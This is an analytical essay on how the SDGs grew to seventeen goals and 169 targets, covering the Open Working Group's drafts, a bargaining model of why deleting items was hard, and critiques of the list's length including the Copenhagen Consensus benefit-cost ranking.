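A numerical target can replace a broad aim with the part of it that is easy to count. The gender goal's only target was equal numbers of girls and boys in school, although its indicators also covered women's paid work and seats in parliament. Friedman mentions a similar worry that a focus on primary enrolment could lower the quality of teaching. If a school takes in twice as many children without hiring a teacher, its enrolment figures improve while each child probably learns less, as the multitask model would predict.

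The drafters noticed some of these problems. Annan's draft had mentioned almost no disease except HIV/AIDS, and health lobbyists persuaded the UN to add malaria and others, arguing that focusing on one disease would distort budgets and plans. The officials who merged the lists in 2001 paired clean water with an indicator for sanitation, because otherwise a country that spent everything on clean water would have looked better than one that improved both. In both cases, they corrected the distortion by adding to the list.

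Uniform targets caused a different distortion. The child mortality goal was a two-thirds cut, whatever the starting point. A country that went from 200 deaths per 1,000 births to 100 would miss the target, while one that went from 30 to 10 would meet it, even though the first had prevented five times as many deaths per 1,000 births. A government or donor that wanted to report a success would have reason to prefer the easier case.

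It is harder to show that the listed goals took effort away from unlisted ones. Friedman's control indicators are slight evidence that they did not, because nearly all of them continued as before, and a large diversion of effort might have slowed some. The test is weak because he chose the controls from the available data and looked for subjects that the goals would hardly affect. It might have missed severe neglect of a subject closer to the goals, such as secondary schooling or mental health.

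### How much of the record is due to brevity

The short list of goals contributed least to the fall in global poverty. New Internationalist, a magazine on development, attributes the fall to China's economic growth and not to the MDGs. China's population is so large that its growth affects the world total, and that growth was well under way before 2000. The world could therefore meet a global target even if the goals changed nothing in most countries.

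Health is a more plausible success, but other causes contributed there too. Friedman lists several that came before the Millennium Summit. A powerful combination of drugs became the standard treatment for HIV in 1997, an international partnership against malaria began in 1998, and creditors started a debt relief scheme in 1996 and expanded it in 2000. Gavi, a fund for vaccines, was also set up in 2000, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002. The MDGs may have helped these two dedicated regimes raise funds, but Gavi at least did not need the list to begin.

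Progress also differed greatly between goals on the same short list. Hezri (2016), in *Broadening the Environmental Dimension in the Post‐2015 Development Agenda*, finds that the environmental goal, though concise and measurable, lagged well behind the others. Even Malaysia, a fairly prosperous country, praised sustainability in its policy documents but hardly made it part of development practice. A place on a list of eight was clearly not enough to ensure progress. It might still have been necessary, but comparing the goals can't settle that, because all eight had the same number of competitors.

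The donors' list of 1996 is a more direct test of brevity because it was shorter than the MDGs but had much the same content. In many countries it had little practical effect until ministers such as Short took it up. Hulme (2010) argues in *Lessons from the Making of the MDGs* that even the MDGs had only limited influence on policy, because the idea behind them, that development should aim at better lives and not only at growth, never became fully established in the institutions that had to act on it.

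A short list made campaigning easier. Short's department could put the case for its goals in a leaflet for supermarket shoppers, and for several years ministers, charities and celebrities repeated much the same message about halving poverty by 2015. Malloch-Brown believes the goals also ended much of the quarrelling between rival schools of development thought, because everyone could discuss results. The list's brevity probably helped with both, as did its numerical targets, its deadline and the approach of the year 2000.

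## How open negotiation produced seventeen goals and 169 targets

The governments that produced the seventeen goals and 169 targets had originally intended to write a short list. At the UN Conference on Sustainable Development (Rio+20), held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012, they agreed to draw up the SDGs. Their outcome document, *The Future We Want*, called for goals that were easy to communicate and "limited in number".

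Governments also made requests that favoured a longer list. The goals had to apply to every country and cover the economic, social and environmental sides of sustainable development "in a balanced way". The process had to be "open to all stakeholders", as quoted in the United Nations' *Report of the Open Working Group of the General Assembly* (2014). Governments didn't say how many goals would count as limited, or which request should take priority if the requests conflicted.

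### Thirty seats for seventy countries

The Rio+20 document called for an Open Working Group of 30 representatives, but 70 countries shared the seats. Six countries had a seat to themselves, pairs shared nine seats, trios shared fourteen and a group of four shared one, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *13th Session of the UN General Assembly’s (UNGA) OWG on SDGs* (2014), a summary by a news service that follows UN talks.

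Countries that shared a seat did not have to agree. Social Watch's *Sustainable development goals adopted amidst differences* explains that members could speak for themselves or through other groupings. Japan shared its seat with Iran and Nepal, and its delegate said at the last meeting that the three did not coordinate their policies, although "we have cooperation and friendship". Governments without a seat could also take part, as could NGOs, so the 30-seat limit did little to restrict the number of participants.

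The group met thirteen times between March 2013 and July 2014 under two co-chairs, Macharia Kamau of Kenya and Csaba Kőrösi of Hungary. The co-chairs reserved the first eight sessions for learning and asked governments not to negotiate yet. Delegates discussed more than 58 issues and heard from 80 experts. Even afterwards, the co-chairs avoided negotiating word by word, which frustrated Argentina and several others. Instead, they listened to comments, issued a new draft and listened again. This gave them a good deal of control over the text, but they could only use it to produce drafts that governments would accept.

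### The count from draft to draft

The table shows how the list changed through 2014. The figures come from the Bulletin, except those for 30 June, which come from the Bulletin's publisher, the research institute IISD (2014).

| Date in 2014 | Stage | Goals or subject areas | Targets | Means-of-implementation targets among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February | First list of "focus areas" | 19 | – | – |
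| 31 March – 4 April | Proposals made at the tenth session | – | Over 300 | – |
| 18 April | Working document | 16 | About 150 | – |
| 2 June | First full draft | 17 | 212 | 46, all under Goal 17 |
| 16 June | Co-chairs' unofficial shorter list | 15 | – | – |
| 30 June | Revised draft | 17 | 147 | 40 |
| 19 July | Adopted proposal | 17 | 169 | 62 |

The number of goals was already high when drafting began. The co-chairs' first list had 19 subject areas, and no later draft had fewer than 15. Most of the increase over the eight Millennium Development Goals therefore came from the range of subjects governments chose to discuss in the first eight sessions, before they began bargaining over a text.

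The first six MDGs became five SDGs, so the net increase came from goals on the environment, the economy, cities, inequality and institutions.

Governments and NGOs presented over 300 targets at the tenth session, and the co-chairs collected all the proposals in a document they called the "Encyclopedia Groupinica". They then cut the list to about 150. After governments commented on that version, the co-chairs restored inequality as a separate subject, which brought the total to 17 goals (IISD, 2014), and the number of targets rose to 212.

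The revised draft of 30 June had 107 ordinary targets and 40 means-of-implementation targets. The final proposal, three weeks later, still had 107 ordinary targets but now had 62 means-of-implementation targets, for a total of 169. The content of the ordinary targets may have changed in that time, but the net increase of 22 came entirely from the means of implementation. Since early June, the number of targets outside Goal 17's list of means had fallen by more than a third, from 166 to 107.

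The governments in the Open Working Group removed many targets but found it much harder to remove a goal.

### The shorter lists on offer

Governments had at least two shorter lists to work from. One came from a High-Level Panel of 27 prominent people, whom the UN Secretary-General had appointed to advise on what should follow the MDGs. In *A new global partnership* (United Nations, 2013), the panel suggested twelve goals and argued that it would be a mistake to discard the MDGs and start again, given their success.

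The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a UN network of scientists, business leaders and development experts, suggested ten goals. When it published a draft for public comment in May 2013, its 75-member Leadership Council had already set a maximum of ten goals with three targets each. Anyone who wanted to add an item had to name an existing one for it to replace (IISD, 2013).

The network received hundreds of detailed submissions in about two weeks, from organisations as varied as Amnesty International, the World Bank and an association of geologists. The final version, SDSN's *An Action Agenda for Sustainable Development* (2013), still had ten headings. Its wording shows some pressure for inclusion. The ninth heading, previously about ecosystems, biodiversity and natural resources, now also named water. The list was short partly because its headings were broad, with one covering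 climate change and clean energy and another covering gender equality, social inclusion and human rights.

A third possible guide was MY World, which UN News' *‘7 million voices’ weigh in on future development agenda in UN survey* (2014) describes as the largest survey the UN had ever run. More than seven million people chose the six issues out of sixteen that mattered most to them and their families. This is the ranking in the United Nations' *We the peoples* (2014):

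1. A good education
2. Better healthcare
3. Better job opportunities
4. An honest and responsive government
5. Affordable and nutritious food
6. Protection against crime and violence
7. Clean water and sanitation
8. Support for people who can't work
9. Equality between men and women
10. Better transport and roads
11. Reliable energy at home
12. Freedom from discrimination and persecution
13. Political freedoms
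14. Protecting forests, rivers and oceans
15. Phone and internet access
16. Action taken on climate change

About two thirds of voters chose education, 56 percent healthcare and 55 percent jobs. No other issue got votes from more than half of them, according to *Education Wins*, an article from the RISE Programme, a research project on schooling. *Education Wins* also points out that the survey selected its voters haphazardly. Most were under 30 and came from countries with low or medium levels of human development, and only 4 percent came from the most developed countries. Climate change came last overall but seventh in Oceania, so a different mix of voters could have produced a different order. Because the seven million voters were volunteers, their ranking may not reflect what the world's population wanted.

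Governments could still have used the vote to shorten the list, since every voter had to leave out ten of the sixteen issues. The UN concluded from the results that the subjects of the Millennium Goals still mattered and that the agenda needed new ones as well. It did not suggest leaving out the issues at the bottom. There is little sign that governments followed the ranking. They gave climate change its own goal although it had come last, and they gave goals to industrialisation and sustainable consumption, which were not among the sixteen options.

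### Attempts to shorten the list

The co-chairs made the most direct attempt to cut the number of goals. On 16 June 2014 they circulated an unofficial list of fifteen that merged inequality with poverty, and climate change with sustainable consumption and production. A few delegations welcomed the idea of fewer goals. Others thought it might do harm, and one suggested that twenty very clear goals could be better. The Bulletin does not name speakers in informal sessions, so its reports do not show which governments opposed which merger.

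Governments used the fear of dilution to argue for a longer list. Some delegates warned that merging inequality with poverty could dilute the focus on ending poverty. Supporters of a goal on sustainable consumption did not want it to "lose space" to climate change. A delegate who favoured a separate goal for the oceans said that marine issues had received very little attention under the MDGs, when all environmental subjects shared a single goal. These worries were reasonable, because a subject can lose attention when it shares a goal with too many others, as well as when the list has too many goals.

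Governments also counted goals to judge the balance between the economic, social and environmental sides of sustainable development. Some participants had suggested twelve goals, four for each side. One delegate later counted two economic goals, five or six social ones and four or five environmental ones. Many developing countries considered two economic goals too few already, so they refused to merge economic growth with industrialisation. Several developed countries preferred to build all three sides into every goal, which would have made the count less important.

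The proposal for fifteen goals failed, and within a week the group returned to its draft of seventeen. The Guardian's *Sustainable development goals* reports that, according to insiders, even getting down to seventeen had been a struggle.

In September 2014, two months after the group had finished, the British prime minister David Cameron, a former co-chair of the High-Level Panel, called for no more than twelve goals. In his speech *I passionately believe that the new goals need to be simple*, he argued that seventeen were too many to communicate, to inspire people or to guide decisions about priorities. He also asked for "a specific goal on honest and responsive government", a subject that several governments wanted to leave out.

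Others who disliked the length had the same difficulty. In Oxfam America's *Getting to less*, a staff member argued for fewer goals but wanted to keep the core poverty goals of the MDGs and add extreme inequality and climate change. People could easily agree that the list was too long because they didn't have to agree on what to remove.

In December 2014 there were reports that Cameron now wanted ten goals and that environmental ones might be dropped. The sustainability news site edie reported that the British parliament's Environmental Audit Committee had urged his government to respect the proposed list. The committee's chair, Joan Walley, agreed that a simple framework would be easier to communicate but argued that a "reductionist approach" would not bring about the changes needed.

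The UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, was more cautious. In a report that same month, he said the goals should be "focused and concise" and arranged the agenda around six essential elements: dignity, people, prosperity, planet, justice and partnership. But he also said the Open Working Group's proposal should remain the basis of the goals, according to UN News' *Road to Dignity by 2030*. The six elements were a way of presenting the seventeen goals and did not replace any of them.

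Governments did much the same in 2015. In the final round of talks they adopted a short preamble about people, planet, prosperity, peace and partnership, which became known as the five P's. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *7th and 8th Sessions of the Intergovernmental Negotiations* (2015) records that the United States, Germany and Britain liked the five P's as a way to explain the agenda to the public, while Indonesia argued that it was not the job of governments to negotiate a media campaign. On the targets, the European Union (EU) and South Korea supported technical corrections, Thailand opposed any revision, and Switzerland asked governments not to break the existing consensus. Governments reached agreement on 2 August 2015, two days late, with seventeen goals and 169 targets.

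### Why adding was easier than deleting

A simple model can show how governments that all want a short list may end up with a long one. Suppose that seventeen groups of countries each have one item to propose. To use invented numbers, a group gains 10 if its own item is on the list and loses 1 for each other item on it, because those items compete with its own for money and attention.

If the list contains k items, the results are:

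result for a group whose item is listed = 10 − (k − 1)

result for a group whose item is not listed = −k

Each group gains 10 from having its own item on the list, whatever the other groups do, so all seventeen ask for theirs. With all seventeen listed, each group gains 10 from its own item and loses 16 from the others, which leaves it at −6, worse off than if there were no list.

| Items on the list | Each group with a listed item | Each group without one | Average for all groups |
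|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | −8 | −2.8 |
| 17 | −6 | – | −6 |

Deleting an item is hard because one group bears the loss, while the benefit is spread thinly across the others. If the groups remove one item from the full list, its owner loses 10 and each of the other sixteen gains 1. Together the sixteen gain more than the owner loses, but none gains enough to justify a serious fight. If decisions require consensus, the owner can block the deletion alone.

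The model may also explain why governments asked for a "limited" number of goals in 2012 and then rejected particular cuts in 2014, and how they could have been sincere both times. Before anyone knows which items will survive, every group prefers a list of eight to a list of seventeen, because the average result is −2.8 instead of −6. Once the eight are known, the nine groups left out would get −8 from the short list and −6 from the full one, so they will block the cut.

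This account doesn't yet explain why all seventeen groups accept the list, since a group facing −6 could walk away and get 0. They would accept it if they also lost something when the talks failed. If each group would lose 20, perhaps through wasted work and damaged relations, then −6 is acceptable. Such losses probably mattered in July 2014, when delegates had spent sixteen months on the text.

Majority voting would change the result. If the groups voted on the items one at a time and considered only the item at hand, each item would fail by sixteen votes to one. But a bare majority of nine groups could agree to vote for each other's items. The list would then be roughly half as long, and those nine groups would end at 2 each, while the other eight would end at −9 each.

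These results depend on how much each added item reduces the value of the others. If the loss is 0.5 instead of 1, each group ends at 10 − 8 = 2 with all seventeen items listed, which is better than having no list. The long list stops being better than none when the loss reaches 10/16, or about 0.6. Some items may also help others, as clean water helps to prevent child deaths. The model can therefore explain how a list could grow too long, but whether the SDGs did so depends on the size of the loss, which critics and defenders dispute.

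Real negotiations were also less accommodating than the model, and some items failed because others objected strongly. The G77 wanted a target on peoples living under foreign occupation, but key Western governments opposed it. The subject ended up in the introduction to the goals, much as the drafters of the Millennium Declaration had put contested promises in a less important paragraph. Cuba wanted separate goals on culture and on population, and Uruguay wanted one on non-discrimination, but neither country succeeded.

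Strong objections did not always succeed. Target 5.6 calls for universal access to sexual and reproductive health and reproductive rights. Many delegations threatened to reject the whole text over it, and a smaller group failed to find a compromise, but the co-chairs kept the target. At the closing meeting Nigeria asked to delete part of it, and Kamau replied that he had presented the text for adoption, not for reopening. The full group then adopted the proposal by acclamation, without a vote, while about twenty delegations were still waiting to speak. In 2000 a few governments had kept reproductive health out of the Millennium Declaration. In 2014 they could record their objections but not remove the target, so consensus here did not require everyone to accept every item.

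### Was consultation the cause?

The UN consulted the public and NGOs about the goals, and it also let every government negotiate the text. There is fairly good evidence that consulting the public and NGOs was not the main reason the list grew.

NGOs were behind some of the 300 proposals at the tenth session, and on 25 June 2014 the UN published a compilation of the additions and amendments NGOs wanted made to the first full draft, according to IISD (2014). But the revised draft released five days later had 65 fewer targets. At the final session, Kamau reminded NGOs that the process belonged to governments and told them to "respect the sanctity of this room".

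The SDSN's list is further evidence, since a fixed limit and a replacement rule were enough to keep it at ten goals through a consultation with hundreds of submissions. The comparison is weak, however, because the network was only giving advice, its council members served in a personal capacity, and nobody whose item was missing could block the report. The case shows that people can consult widely and still keep a list short if someone has the authority to refuse additions, but not that 193 governments would have accepted such a limit.

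NGOs may have had more influence than the drafts show, because they could persuade a government to propose an item as its own. Still, consultation probably supplied ideas and supporters for many items, while governments decided among themselves how many survived.

The goals cover so many subjects largely because governments merged two sets of talks. The SDGs came out of Rio+20, where the environment was central, while a separate process sought a successor to the MDGs, which were mainly about poverty. In September 2013 governments decided on a single framework with one set of goals. Chasek, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Getting to 2030*, describe the outcome of the two tracks as a fine balance among competing interests. They attended all the sessions as writers for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, so their account is well informed but not independent of the Bulletin's.

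A list meant to replace only the MDGs would have had less reason to include the oceans or sustainable consumption. But two separate lists might have had as many goals between them, so the merger may have done more to gather goals onto one list than to create new ones. The merger also doesn't explain why governments needed seventeen goals to cover the combined subjects, since the SDSN covered poverty, health, schooling, climate, biodiversity, cities and government in ten goals.

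The need for agreement among governments is the more convincing explanation here. Governments rejected the co-chairs' list of fifteen goals, even though it covered the same subjects as the list of seventeen, because each merger meant that somebody lost a separate goal. The MDG process showed some of the same pressure on a much smaller scale. In the 1990s, the donors' group chose several goals over one partly to win over more NGOs.

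Some governments valued the length of the list. Benin's delegate, speaking for the least developed countries, said the number of goals made it possible to highlight the world's major challenges. Timor-Leste's delegate praised the "big voice" given to small missions. Such countries had little say in choosing the MDGs, and a longer list may have been worth accepting in order to take part. It may also have made the goals harder to disown than the MDGs, which an American ambassador had dismissed as the work of UN officials.

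Demands for finance account for many of the 169 targets but hardly any of the seventeen goals. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, developing countries agreed to follow a greener path in return for money, technology and help with building capacity. They felt that richer countries had not kept their side of the bargain, and that MDG 8, on the global partnership, had failed for the same reason. The G77 therefore insisted that each new goal have its own means-of-implementation targets, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that some countries hinted they might reject the whole agenda without them.

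Richer countries wanted to keep these targets together in Goal 17. They argued that spreading them out would cause duplication and that other UN talks were already dealing with finance. Governments eventually put 19 of the targets under Goal 17 and 43 under the other goals, although the targets were weaker than developing countries had first asked for. These 62 targets make up 37 percent of the 169. Without them there would still have been 107, about five times as many as the MDGs had.

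This part of the list is hard to describe as a set of competing priorities. A target to finance health services is meant to help achieve the health goal, and Libya's delegate, speaking for African countries, said that no goal would be achieved without such means. But a target that nobody pays for still lengthens the list and adds to the work of reporting on it.

The fear of reopening the text explains why the list wasn't shortened after July 2014, but not how it became long. At the closing meeting, one delegation after another accepted a proposal it partly disliked. India's delegate described it as containing "things we deeply dislike and things we deeply like". The EU warned that if other governments began to change the text, it would want changes too. Accepting one government's change would have left no obvious reason to refuse the next, so even a sensible deletion could have put the whole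 agreement at risk.

Many of these governments also thought they were accepting only a proposal. Tanzania's delegate, for example, said he would not prevent its adoption because there would be further negotiation in the General Assembly. The British delegate, speaking also for Australia and the Netherlands, complained about several parts of the text but feared that reopening it would upset its balance. On 10 September 2014 the General Assembly decided that the proposal would be the "main basis" for the new goals. Later that month Cameron said that seventeen goals were too many, although his own government had already helped to send them forward.

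## The argument that priorities were lost, premise by premise

Many people shared Cameron's view that the list was too long. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who runs a think tank called the Copenhagen Consensus Center, made the fullest case against it in 2015, and several economists and journalists pressed parts of the same argument. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Money, staff and political attention are limited.
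2. A list of goals can steer them only if it makes clear what comes first.
3. A list of 169 targets that governments call "integrated and indivisible" does not make this clear.
4. Governments then choose among the targets on grounds other than how much good each one does.

The critics conclude that dilution will leave the poorest people with less than they would have received under a short list. All four premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone.

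### Limited money, staff and attention

Lomborg, writing for Project Syndicate, put global development spending up to 2030 at more than $2.5 trillion, or about $167 billion a year. He asked whether the SDG target of giving everyone access to green public spaces was really a top priority when almost a billion people went to bed hungry.

Bibek Debroy, an economist on an Indian government advisory panel, was more concerned about staff. The World Economic Forum's *Do we need fewer development goals?* reports that he said at a UN press conference, "17 goals, 169 targets? We'll go nuts," and asked people to imagine the plight of countries that had to collect the data. The UN's representative in India agreed that there were too many goals to carry out or measure, but said member states had decided the number. Lomborg claimed that collecting the data could cost almost two years' worth of aid, or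 up to 13 percent of the aid for the whole fifteen years.

Defenders of the SDGs reply that total funding can grow, because new subjects bring new supporters. American foundations put $217 billion towards the SDGs between 2016 and 2020, according to research cited in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *It's Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals*. But the goals are so broad that most charitable grants would fit under one of them, so the figure doesn't show how much of the money was new. Private investment has been disappointing. The historian Adam Tooze, quoted in the Global Summitry Project's *The Fate of the SDGs and indeed Global Development*, says public money rarely attracts more than cents on the dollar from private investors.

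In Project Syndicate's *Politics in the Way of Progress*, the economist Bradford DeLong accepts that seventeen goals are too many but argues that the world is rich enough to meet them and that political cynicism, rather than scarcity, prevents it from doing so. Aid is also only a small part of the money involved. Kenny (2015), an economist at the Center for Global Development and a critic of the long list, notes that even low-income countries spend more than five times as much of their own money on health and education as they receive in total aid.

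The premise that goals compete for money and attention is hard to deny for a minister with a fixed budget this year. It is weaker over fifteen years, because budgets can grow. Attention is harder to expand than money, but a broad agenda may reduce some of the competition for it. Homi Kharas makes this case in Brookings' *I expect great outcomes from the Sustainable Development Goals*, arguing that the goals are bringing together people in peacekeeping, development and environmental work who had long worked separately.

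### Whether a list has to put something first

Kenny believes that the Millennium Development Goals could motivate people because they were simple and clear, and he called the drafts of the SDGs "overwrought and obese". Jeffrey Sachs, an economist and a leading supporter of the MDGs, likewise says in *From Millennium Development Goals to Sustainable Development Goals* that eight easily understood goals with deadlines helped to create public pressure and hold politicians to account. Devpolicy's *The SDGs, Kenny Rogers and making choices* (2015) adds that the MDGs were effective partly because they left important things out.

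The MDGs were not ranked by importance either. A government that took all eight seriously still had to choose between schools and clinics. Admirers of the MDGs therefore value them for selecting a few subjects. In *Lost in Transformation?*, Langford (2016) uses the term "boosting" for the prominence that a short list gives to issues governments have long neglected. He thinks the limited evidence suggests that boosting worked best for subjects such as sanitation and maternal mortality.

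But besides selecting priorities, a list can set norms, meaning shared expectations about what a decent government does. Langford points out that campaigners fought for particular SDG targets and can now use them as a political resource at home. A women's organisation, for example, can remind its government that it agreed to reproductive rights in target 5.6. The target can be useful for this even if nobody has ranked it above the others.

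Kenny largely accepts this. He suspects that including maternal mortality among the MDGs encouraged efforts to measure it. Since he thought a focused list was already out of reach in 2015, he wanted negotiators to add neglected subjects, such as all-weather roads and the publication of government contracts. He particularly liked the target on legal identity, because more than a third of births go unregistered and progress is easy to measure.

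But a long list can also weaken norms. Kenny describes activists who already had their subject in the draft and then campaigned for several more mentions, because one target among 169 no longer seemed enough to show that it mattered. A short list has the opposite problem, because its few norms are powerful even when they are badly chosen. Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein argue, in work summarised by Policy Forum's *Sustainable development goals or a dog's breakfast*, that some MDG targets were poorly chosen and had unintended distorting effects.

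### 169 targets described as indivisible

*The 169 Commandments* (The Economist, March 2015) complained that every lobby group had "pitched in for its own special interest". The magazine's best-known line, which Devpolicy quotes, is that "a set of 169 commandments means, in practice, no priorities at all". The economist William Easterly, an aid sceptic, called the goals "so encyclopedic that everything is top priority, which means nothing is a priority" (quoted in Betteridge, 2015, *Easterly on the SDGs*). Phyllis Pomerantz, a development scholar, made the same point in almost the same words. Lomborg dismissed the phrase "integrated and indivisible" as nonsense.

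Some of this argument is exaggerated. *SDGs*, from Lomborg's own Copenhagen Consensus Center, counts more than 1,400 suggested promises. Even allowing for duplicates, governments must have rejected a great many of them, although Lomborg wrote that the drafters seemed to have thrown in everything they had heard. The resolution also puts poverty and the people furthest behind first, so it is wrong to say that it has "no priorities at all".

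That still leaves most of the choice open. A health minister who starts with the poorest villages must also decide whether they need a midwife more than a well. Ending poverty was also only one of three overarching objectives in the Open Working Group's proposal, alongside sustainable consumption and production and the protection of natural resources.

The better defence of "indivisible" is that the targets depend on each other. New America's *There's a Right Order to Saving the World* compares them to the parts of a house, where nobody debates whether the walls are a higher priority than the roof, because the house needs both. The Economist concedes there is "truth" in the argument that poverty is rooted in a whole system of inequality and injustice.

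But even a builder has to decide what to do first. If a country can afford only part of the work each year and starts with roads, some children will wait longer for a school, and those who wait past 2030 will have lost out by the goals' own standard. Some targets also depend less on the others, and vaccination, for example, doesn't have to wait for sustainable tourism. The comparison with a building is a good reason not to judge every target separately, but it doesn't show that all 169 are equally urgent.

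### What the scientific review found

Two international bodies representing scientists, the International Council for Science (ICSU) and the International Social Science Council (ISSC), reviewed the draft targets in February 2015. Their *Review of Targets for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2015), written by more than 40 authors from 21 countries, rated each target green, amber or red. The ratings were based on whether scientific evidence supported the target, whether it took account of the economic, social and environmental sides together, and whether it was specific enough for governments to carry out and monitor.

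| Rating | Targets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Well developed | 49 | 29% |
| Should be more specific | 91 | 54% |
| Requires significant work | 29 | 17% |

The International Council for Science's press release, *Global Sustainable Development Goals need clearer, more measurable targets* (2015), called the last group of targets "weak or non-essential", which suggests that governments could have dropped them. The review's summary says only that they needed significant work.

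The ratings support the critics' complaint about vagueness much more than their complaint about length. Seven targets in ten needed better wording, but deleting the 29 lowest-rated targets would still have left 140. A high rating doesn't mean a target is important, since a trivial target can be specific. The reviewers judged the SDGs a major improvement on the MDGs overall, because they dealt with inequality, wasteful consumption and weak institutions.

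The review also only partly supports calling the goals "integrated". It agrees that most goals affect each other, and that governments can't end poverty without progress on food, jobs and inequality. But it finds the goals far less integrated than the science would justify, with each presented mostly in isolation. It also warns that goals can conflict, since farming more land to end hunger, for example, can destroy habitats and pollute water. It asks governments to spell out such conflicts in a later document and to add a single overarching goal. The goal it suggests is a prosperous, high quality of life that people share fairly and can sustain, which is too broad to determine what should come first.

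### Who should choose

Lomborg expected leaders to go home, realise they could not work on 169 targets at once, and pick fewer, but he could "only hope" that they would choose the ones that did the most good. Edward Carr was more pessimistic in Scientific American's *Sustainable Development Goals Offer Something for Everyone--and Will Not Work*. He argued that a plan without priorities lets everyone in the development business carry on as before and protects every interest except, perhaps, that of the global poor.

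The resolution gives governments plenty of room to do this. Easterly identified what the blogger jdhollowayiii (2015) calls "escape clauses". One is the provision for national targets. Another is target 17.15, which asks countries to respect each other's "policy space and leadership". Easterly reads it as allowing governments to do whatever they want about the other 168 targets.

But freedom to choose is not necessarily a fault. Reddy and Kvangraven (2015) argue that concentrating on goals instead of targets leaves room for flexibility, innovation and "fuller democratic accountability". If voters want electricity and secondary schools more than a further cut in malaria, a government that follows their wishes is choosing on grounds other than benefit per dollar, but it is doing what a democratic government should do. A list of priorities that conflicted with that choice would have needed some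 better authority behind it than a group of donors or economists.

This defence is weaker where citizens can't remove their government, and even a fair vote can leave the poorest in a minority. It also doesn't apply to donors, whose voters live in other countries. So national choice can be legitimate and the poorest can still lose, as the critics fear. To show that the poorest do lose, the critics need a way to compare how much good different targets would do. Lomborg's think tank tried to provide one.

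### Nineteen targets chosen by benefit per dollar

The project took about 18 months. According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Nobel Laureates Guide to Smarter Global Targets to 2030*, 82 economists and 44 other specialists, along with UN agencies and NGOs, contributed more than 100 analyses. They compared targets by a benefit–cost ratio:

benefit–cost ratio = value of the benefits in dollars ÷ cost in dollars

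A target with a benefit-cost ratio above 1 does more good than it costs. The benefits include better health, a better environment and higher income, and the analysts converted them all into dollars so that they could compare targets as different as vaccinating people and protecting coral reefs. The Copenhagen Consensus Center (2016) rated a target "phenomenal" if there was robust evidence that its benefits were more than 15 times its cost.

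A panel of three economists reviewed the research and chose 19 targets. Its members were Finn Kydland and Thomas Schelling, both Nobel laureates, and Nancy Stokey of the University of Chicago. The table gives six of the targets, with the estimates the panel published in *Smart Development Goals*.

| Target | Cost a year | Estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut chronic child malnutrition by 40% | $11 billion | 68 million fewer malnourished children every year |
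| Halve malaria infection | $0.6 billion | 440,000 lives saved a year |
| Cut tuberculosis deaths by 90% | $8 billion | Up to 1.3 million more lives saved a year |
| Make family planning available to everyone | $3.6 billion | 150,000 fewer maternal deaths |
| Halve the loss of coral reefs | $3 billion | 3 million hectares of reef preserved |
| Triple preschool places in sub-Saharan Africa | Up to $6 billion | At least 30 million more children a year in preschool |

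The Center estimated that each dollar spent on the 19 targets would bring $20 to $40 of benefit, compared with less than $10 if donors spread the money evenly over all 169. Daily Sabah's *Study* (2015) reports that the panel wanted the UN to choose like a "savvy shopper with limited funds".

The ranking depends heavily on how the analysts value a life. At $8 billion for up to 1.3 million lives, the tuberculosis target costs about $6,200 per life saved. If lives saved were the only benefit counted, the target would pass the threshold of 15 only with each life valued at more than about $92,000. With a lower value, health programmes would fall in the ranking relative to projects that mainly raise incomes.

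The discount rate also matters. It is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year people wait for it. A benefit of $100 in thirty years is worth about $41 today at 3 percent and $23 at 5 percent. Preschool and climate policy pay off slowly, so a higher rate lowers their estimated value relative to bed nets.

Some benefits are also very hard to price. The Copenhagen Consensus Center rated targets on governance and corruption as "uncertain", so they had little chance of a place among the 19, even though honest government came fourth in the UN's MY World survey. Webb objects in *Post-2015 Consensus*, a paper for the same project, that the ratios miss how health targets support each other and do not handle human rights well. A tuberculosis programme may work far better where clinics already have trained nurses, but its separate ratio would not show how much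 the training contributed.

Lomborg's claim that the 19 targets would do four times as much good is also weak because it compares them with spreading money evenly across all 169 targets, and he himself says that no government would try to work on them all. Suppose the 19 best targets return $30 per dollar and the other 150 return $5. An even spread would return about $8 per dollar, so moving all the money to the best targets would nearly quadruple the benefit. But a government that already spent half its money on the best targets would get $17.50 per dollar, and moving the rest would raise its benefit by only about 70 percent.

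Donors also couldn't buy all 19. The panel's list included the Doha Round, a set of world trade talks. Lomborg's *The U.N. Chose Way Too Many New Development Goals*, in TIME magazine, puts the benefits of completing it at around $2,000 for each dollar of cost. Completing it requires agreement between governments, which an aid budget can't produce. The same is true of ending fossil fuel subsidies, taxing pollution and giving women equal rights to property. These policies may be excellent, but they don't compete for aid money in the way the scarcity argument assumes.

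*Save 4.2 million lives and generate $1.1 trillion in economic benefits*, a later ranking that uses similar methods and covers 2023 to 2030, recommends twelve policies that cost $41 billion a year and have a combined ratio of 52. It again includes tuberculosis, malaria, nutrition, vaccination and trade, but it omits all four environmental targets of 2015 and adds skilled migration and electronic procurement by governments. The case for cheap health programmes therefore looks strong, but the exact list depends on what the analysts study and how they value it.

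Anderljung argues in *Weighing the World* that critics should not treat the project only as a literal decision procedure, because it had several competing aims. As a demonstration that some targets would do far more good per dollar than others, the project is persuasive even if its numbers contain large errors. It supports the premise that choosing targets on other grounds could do much less good, but it doesn't establish how badly governments would choose.

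### Would a short list have done more for the poorest?

The Economist called the long list a betrayal of the world's poorest people, and Lomborg wrote that it would leave them far worse off than they could be. Both claims assume that the alternative was a short list designed for the poorest. Governments negotiating a list of ten might instead have kept the items with the most powerful supporters.

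Benefit per dollar also differs from benefit to the poorest. The panel's 19 targets include coral reefs and chronic disease, which matter to people at many income levels, although Lomborg says a large share of the benefits would go to the worst-off. Reinert (2020), in *From Sustainable Development Goals to Basic Development Goals*, also asks whether the SDGs need priorities within them, but would set them by a different principle. Someone can therefore accept that the list needed priorities without accepting Lomborg's.

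How much was lost also depends on how much influence any list of goals has. Kenny sides with the other critics but weakens their case, because he thinks even the MDGs had only a marginal effect on development. He ends his essay by suggesting that a "sprawling and implausible" set of goals might do almost as well as a focused one. A second writer at the Center for Global Development argues that targets alone make little difference and that progress depends on the policies and budgets governments adopt at home.

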